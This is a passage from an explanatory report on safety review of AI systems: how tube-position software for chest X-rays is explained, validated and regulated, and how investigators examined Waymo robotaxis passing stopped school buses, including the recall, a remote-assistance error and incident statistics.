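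Defenders also say that explanations help doctors decide when to overrule the software. The evidence for this is weak for heatmaps and stronger for outputs that doctors can check. In the feeding-tube pilot, the displayed path showed a coil that the software did not report in its verdict. No study has yet measured how often busy staff would notice such a mismatch.

The two sides disagree less when "explanation" includes more than heatmaps. Hospitals have to rely on validation to decide whether to use a product, because explanations of individual films cannot show how often it fails. A heatmap can help a developer work out what to validate. During use, a measurement that the doctor can check on the film offers more protection than a heatmap, because the doctor can see if it is wrong. The July 2026 review *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* similarly treats explanations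 as support for a decision, not as proof that a model is safe.

### What US and EU rules ask

Neither US nor EU rules require a heatmap. They mostly call for manufacturers to tell users what a product does, how well it performed and where it may fail.

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so a manufacturer cannot exempt a tube-position product from FDA regulation by adding an explanation. For radiology software that alerts staff to urgent films, federal regulations require test results that include enough cases from important subgroups, including those defined by clinically relevant confounders and by how the image was taken. A chest drain is such a confounder for a pneumothorax alert. The labelling must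 also describe situations in which the software may fail.

FDA guidance goes further but is not binding. When Jabbour and colleagues published their study in 2023, the agency was already encouraging developers to make a model's logic transparent enough for clinicians to review. Draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that manufacturers report performance by subgroup and consider using a "model card", a short summary of a model's purpose, data, performance and limits.

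The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires a device's instructions to state its performance and limitations. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds requirements for "high-risk" systems, including AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. Most diagnostic software needs this assessment.

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes the Act as requiring clinical AI to explain its reasoning to users, but the Act's wording is less specific. Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must state its accuracy, its foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it, which includes being able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency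 to over-rely on it, and disregard or override its output.

A displayed distance with marks on the tip and the carina would serve both articles well. A heatmap might satisfy a lenient assessor, but Jabbour and colleagues' results give reason to question whether it enables anyone to override the system.

Under the Act as adopted, these high-risk requirements will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 August 2028 at the latest. A month later it proposed a reform of device law under which they would no longer apply directly to medical devices. Manufacturers planning a submission need to check the current text for the date and route that apply to them.

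### What to ask of a tube-position product

A hospital or regulator can ask for more evidence than the rules require. For a product that assesses breathing tubes, four kinds of evidence would address most of the concerns above.

**Error near the limits.** The manufacturer should report results separately for tubes within about 10 mm of each limit, as well as an overall average. The number of these films matters as much as the percentage. If a product flags 45 of 50 tubes that are slightly too deep, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 78% to 97%. If it flags 180 of 200, the range narrows to about 85% to 94%. At least two readers should have measured each of these films, since doctors often disagree about exactly where the carina is.

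**Results by subgroup.** The reviewer should first ask what the classifier could be detecting instead of the target finding, as in the chest drain example. For breathing tubes, one candidate is a collapsed left lung. A tube left too deep in the right main airway can eventually cause this collapse, so a classifier could learn to flag the collapse instead of the tube's position. It would then miss a tube that staff had misplaced ten minutes earlier, when pulling it back could still prevent the collapse. The manufacturer should therefore report sensitivity for deep tubes with and without a collapsed lung.

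The hardest comparison in the Munich study is a good model for this test. The reviewer can ask how well the product separates tubes that are too deep but haven't caused a collapse from well-placed tubes in patients whose lung has collapsed for another reason. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses a similar design for pneumothorax, with a test set balanced across all four combinations of disease and drain. Such a set doesn't reflect how common each combination is on a ward, so an ordinary test is still needed.

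Comparisons between hospitals or patient groups also need a similar mix of cases. Suppose a product is right on 70% of tubes near a limit and 99% of the others. Its accuracy is about 82% at a hospital where 60% of tubes are near a limit and about 93% at one where 20% are, even though it performs the same on each type of tube at both. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by drawing the same mix of findings and labels for every demographic group.

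Some subgroups will not appear in any record. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) warns that checks by recorded attributes miss failures caused by unrecorded properties of the image signal. The reviewer should also ask to see the misclassified films, or at least a radiologist's account of what they have in common, because that is how the chest drain was found.

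**Tests with moved devices.** The manufacturer should show that moving the tip in an image changes the output correctly, using the controls described in the previous section. If the product reports a distance, moving the tip 20 mm towards the carina should reduce that distance by 20 mm, within the product's stated error. Removing an unrelated device, such as a feeding tube or a monitor wire, should leave the distance unchanged.

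The product should mark the tip and the carina on the film and show the distance between them, the limit it applied and some indication of uncertainty. If it gives only an alert, a doctor who doubts the alert has to measure the film from scratch.

The manufacturer should then test the display on the clinicians who will use it, as Jabbour and colleagues did with heatmaps. It would randomly assign them to see either the verdict alone or the verdict with the marked measurement. The films should include deliberate errors, such as a mark on the end of a feeding tube instead of the breathing tube. The test should measure how often each group overrules wrong verdicts and how often it overrules right ones. If the two groups catch equally few errors, the reviewer should not count the display as a safeguard.

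## What explanation failures mean for driving safety review

A doctor can check a displayed distance against the X-ray before acting on it, but a driverless car acts within moments, so reviewers mostly work afterwards from records of what the car did. Since October 2025, US investigators have used such records to find out why Waymo's driverless taxis drove past stopped school buses.

### When a car has to wait

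While children get on or off, a US school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign from the driver's side. According to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, all 50 states require vehicles to stop for a bus showing both signals. The states differ on which vehicles must stop. The table shows how three of them treat a car that meets a bus with its signals on.

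| Position of the car | Texas | Washington | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the bus | Must wait | Must wait | Must wait |
| Oncoming, on a five-lane road with no divider | Must wait | May pass | Must wait |
| Oncoming, on the other side of a central barrier | May pass | May pass | Must wait |

A model could detect the school bus, its lights, its stop arm and every lane marking and still need the car's location, because the rules on when to stop for a school bus vary by state.

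A driver who stops for a school bus in Texas must also stay stopped until the bus moves off, its signals stop or its driver waves the car on, whereas a driver at an ordinary stop sign can go once the way is clear. In *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026), the Austin school district's head of transport said that Waymo's cars treated a bus like a stop sign and that some did not stop at all.

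### From Atlanta to the recall query

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off, and continued down the left side past the stop arm. The bus may have hidden the arm at first, but the car then drove right past it.

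NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October. It thought similar incidents had very likely happened already, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

Austin had better records than Atlanta because its school district had fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses in 2024. By 20 November, the district had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars. In one, according to Carrier Management (2025), the car passed while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had solved the problem, but Waymo declined.

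Waymo had changed its software by then. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), it sent the fix to its cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. The recall involved no further software changes because every car already had the update.

The school district complained that five of its 19 incidents came after Waymo announced the fix on 5 November. Some of the cars involved may not have received it yet. The incidents in January 2026 are stronger evidence against the fix, because Waymo had updated the whole fleet by then. The district's count had reached 24 by mid-January, and the NTSB, which cannot order a recall, opened its own inquiry.

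On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether Waymo's fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete.

That is a serious finding, but a majority after the fix doesn't show that the fix had no effect. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks. If NHTSA counted incidents up to the day it opened the query, the later period contained about 36 weeks of school. At an unchanged weekly rate, 36 of every 45 incidents, or 80%, would fall after the fix. If the fix had cut the rate by 70%, the share would still be

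0.3 × 36 / (9 + 0.3 × 36) ≈ 55%

If Waymo's cars were driving more, the improvement could be even larger. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot work out the true rate because the total number of incidents is confidential. But if the fleet still illegally passes school buses, the remedy is incomplete, even if it removed most of the violations.

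### A bus with priority

Waymo's recall report traces the behaviour to two parts of its software that worked badly together. The cars had long had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including public and school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software could wrongly determine that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would then drive on to get out of the way.

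On this account, the software recognised the bus as a vehicle that needed special treatment but applied the wrong relation to it, treating the car as being in the bus's way when the car should have waited for it. After the fix, staying put for a bus with active signals takes priority over clearing the way.

Waymo says the feature had caused no such trouble before the August release. The new prediction method may well have been better on average. Testing either part alone could therefore have missed the problem. To catch it, engineers would have had to rerun scenes with stopped school buses after changing how the software predicted everything else.

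In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman objects that this explanation doesn't match the videos. The recall report describes cars that were stopped or stopping and then set off again, but in many of the videos the car neither stopped nor visibly slowed. Cars that did stop and then go generally weren't moving out of a bus's way. The objection suggests that there was more than one cause, and the November update's other changes to behaviour around school buses are consistent with that.

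Waymo recalled its software again in June 2026 after a similar conflict between goals. According to the recall report (NHTSA, 2026), cars on freeways had prioritised avoiding other hazards over a lane closure, or had failed to recognise the construction zone. This time Waymo restricted freeway driving until it understood the causes, a precaution it had refused to take around school buses.

### The remote worker's answer

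The best-documented incident happened in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, and NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of it. A school bus had stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car was approaching from the opposite direction. The road has four through lanes and a turning lane but no divider, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to wait.

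The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote assistance centre the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by before a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the bus's arms were still out. A car behind it followed, and nobody was hurt.

The human check turned a correct decision into a violation. The NTSB has not yet determined why the worker answered "No" or what the worker's screen showed. The wording of the question may have contributed, because it combined whether the vehicle was a school bus with whether its signals were active, and a "No" could refer to either. The worker did not have to say whether the car could go, but the car treated the "No" as permission.

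The other traffic could also have misled the worker. Four cars had driven past the bus by the time the worker replied, and when cars pass a bus freely, it usually means that nobody has to stop. If the passing cars influenced the answer, the worker relied on the kind of shortcut that misleads image classifiers.

Waymo's remote staff don't watch the cars continuously. Waymo's *Advice, not control* explains that they answer specific requests and that the driving system can use or reject their advice. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that about 70 are on duty at any time, for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars. A worker who receives a request therefore hasn't seen how the scene developed.

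*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on the claim that cars can reject bad advice. It also asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence was to blame, but neither seems likely. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres, and the stop arms were out for the whole exchange. The workers without US licences are overseas, while the worker who replied to the car was in Michigan. The point about rejecting advice is stronger, since the car could have kept waiting after the reply.

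How a system combines the two judgements matters more than who makes them. Suppose that at 1,000 buses with active signals, the car's software fails to recognise the signals 20 times and a remote worker fails 20 times, independently. If either can let the car proceed, it wrongly drives on about 40 times. If both must agree that no signals are active, it does so less than once. In practice the errors would overlap, because the worker and the software may depend on the same camera images, but requiring agreement would still be much safer. However, cars would sometimes wait unnecessarily behind a parked bus, much as Oliver and colleagues' combined check on breathing tubes raised more false alarms.

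Regulators cannot yet say how reliable remote staff are. All seven companies that Markey's office asked refused to disclose how often their remote workers intervene, and the United States has no federal standards for their work.

### Waymo's safety figures

In its reply to the November 2026 query, quoted by Bot Mutiny, Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". That would be a real change from the previous autumn, but a citation requires somebody to record the violation and pursue it. Austin has cameras on every bus, while reports in Atlanta have depended more on people who happened to see a violation. The period since March also includes the summer holidays.

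Waymo also told an Austin television station, in a statement Koopman quotes, that its overall rate of crashes that injure pedestrians is a twelfth of the human benchmark. If that figure is right, it is a strong argument for the cars in general, but it doesn't measure how they behave around school buses, which they encounter in only a tiny part of their driving. The collapsed-lung classifier similarly had a high overall score despite its weakness on untreated patients.

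It is hard to tell whether Waymo's cars do better than human drivers at stopping for school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed they did after its November fix. Koopman estimates that they do worse. Austin had about 200 Waymo cars and 24 violations, or 12 for every 100 cars. Human drivers had about 7,000 violations in an area of roughly 700,000 people, or about one for every 100 people.

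That comparison is unfair to Waymo because a taxi drives much farther than a private car. In October 2025, NHTSA put the fleet at about 2,000 cars and two million miles a week, or about 1,000 miles per car each week. If a private car covers 200 to 250 miles a week, the gap per mile is about two and a half to three times, not twelve. Most of the 24 violations also happened before the fix was complete, so they provide little evidence about the updated cars. The right measure is the share of encounters with a stopped school bus that end in a violation, and NHTSA has asked Waymo for the number of encounters.

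Koopman argues that a robotaxi must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each situation, not just on average, and that a company should keep its cars out of situations they handle badly. One reader of Koopman's articles replied that a system with rare weaknesses may still save lives overall, and that it would be wrong to sacrifice those lives.

The reply would be stronger if Waymo had to choose between driving past school buses and not driving at all. Bus timetables and stops are public, so Waymo could have kept its cars away from buses that were picking up children. The district's request was much broader, covering more than eight hours of each school day, including the busiest times for commuters. If Waymo's cars do injure fewer pedestrians, replacing them with human drivers for that long would also have put pedestrians at greater risk.

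### What investigators can examine

In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (December 2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for video of every incident, from at least 30 seconds before the violation to 30 seconds after it, and for recordings of any remote assistance. It also requested a replay that shows the video alongside the car's planned path, the paths it predicted for other road users, and everyone's speed. Waymo must also briefly explain each decision. If the replay doesn't make the behaviour fully understandable, the company has to add views of other data that influenced it. Failure to answer can cost Waymo up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

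Records like these can show that an explanation is wrong. For each video in which a car drove on, NHTSA can check whether the software had calculated that the car was blocking a priority vehicle. If it had not, the recall report's explanation doesn't cover that incident. Koopman could challenge the explanation from the videos alone.

The table compares this evidence with the explanation methods from earlier sections, using the example of a car that stops for a school bus and then drives on.

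| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Video from the bus | Whether the signals were on and the car waited | What the car's software calculated |
| Log of labels and predicted paths | Whether the software recognised the bus and expected it to move | Why a learned model made that prediction |
| Rerun with the scene changed | Whether the planned path depends on the signals | Whether the car would react the same way on the road |
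| Heatmap | Roughly which parts of the image mattered | Whether the bus counted as something to wait for or to make way for |
| Written reason from a VLM | Which relation the model put into words | Whether the planned path depended on that relation |

A heatmap would be especially misleading here. It could highlight the bus and its stop arm both for a car that waits correctly and for one whose software wrongly classifies the car as being in the way. An investigator would see that the software had used the right part of the image but learn nothing about the mistake.

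Logs also have a weakness, because the manufacturer holds them. In Austin, investigators had evidence independent of Waymo from the district's cameras, which showed that the remote worker had made an error. Without that footage, the NTSB would have had only Waymo's recordings of whether the arms were out.

Simulations can answer questions about what would have happened otherwise, but their results depend on who builds them. After a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, Waymo compared the car with a computer model of a human driver in its account of the crash. Such a comparison depends heavily on how alert the modelled driver is and when that driver slows down, so an investigator needs those assumptions as well as the result.

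### When the log has no labels

Investigators reconstructed the Tempe crash from stored labels and predicted paths, which an end-to-end network does not have to produce. If a car driven by such a network drove past a school bus, the log might contain the camera images, the chosen path and a very large set of network activations.

A developer can train the network to also report objects and predicted paths for investigators to read, but the planned path may not depend on those outputs. The feeding-tube models had the same problem: their verdicts barely depended on the outlines they displayed. The developer would have to show that changing the stop arm's reported state inside the network also changes the planned path.

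The company could also store the sensor data and the exact software version, so that investigators can rerun the network on altered scenes. In the Austin recording, they could retract the stop arms and turn off the lights, and the car should then proceed. Removing the other passing cars should not change what the car does. If it drives on only when other cars pass, it has learned to follow traffic. Investigators could also add a central barrier, in which case Texas law would let an oncoming car pass. These tests need no labels in the log, but the company would have to keep old software working and give investigators access to it.

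A developer can also add a separate program with written rules after the network. For a school bus, the program would detect the signals, look up the state's law, work out which side of the road the bus is on and block any path that breaks the rule. Its log would record that relation explicitly, so an investigator could see which step went wrong. Waymo says that a separate system checks proposed paths against traffic law, as described earlier. The recall report does not cover that check, so it is unclear why the check failed to stop the cars.

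Koopman suspects that Waymo's move towards end-to-end learning caused the school bus problem, because such systems may handle ordinary driving well but rare rules badly. Koopman acknowledges in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that this is speculation, and the recall report gives a more specific cause.

### What the rules require

In the United States, an automated driving system does not need federal approval before it carries passengers. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and none of those standards tests whether a car waits for a school bus. Koopman has proposed adding one that does.

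A federal order in force since 2021 requires companies to report certain crashes. It usually doesn't cover a car that passes a school bus without hitting anything, so NHTSA first heard about the Atlanta incident from the media. States fill some of this gap. Texas passed a law in 2025 requiring companies to get state authorisation before running commercial driverless services. Companies must declare that their cars can obey traffic law and carry a recording device, but the declaration doesn't test whether the cars can do so. In California, police have been able since July 2026 to send a manufacturer a formal notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law.

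Companies that follow UL 4600, a voluntary US standard, write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for Waymo might include the claim that its cars wait at every school bus where the law requires it. The January incidents would contradict that claim, whatever Waymo's overall crash rate. The company would then have to change the software, restrict where it drives or withdraw the claim.

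The EU requires vehicles to be approved before sale. Under its 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, the manufacturer must document its safety concept, and the authorities audit the manufacturer's safety management and test the vehicle on tracks and roads. If the manufacturer relies on simulation, it must show that the simulation is credible. Manufacturers must also report safety problems that appear in service.

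UN Regulation 157, which many countries outside the United States apply, covers cars that drive themselves on motorways while a human stays ready to take over. It requires a recorder that logs when the system was active, when it signalled the driver to take over, and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. These records would show whether the system or the human was driving, but not whether the system had misclassified a waiting bus as one the car was blocking. In January 2026, a UN working party agreed a draft regulation for automated driving in general, with a vote planned for June. New UN regulations usually come into force at least six months after the vote, so this one was unlikely to apply before 2027.

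In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to drive to an acceptably safe standard and, separately, to have an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. A good crash record would help with the first condition but would not satisfy the second. The Act also creates inspectors who can investigate incidents without assigning blame. The government aims to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. The detailed safety principles will determine how much evidence companies must provide about particular situations, such as a stopped bus.
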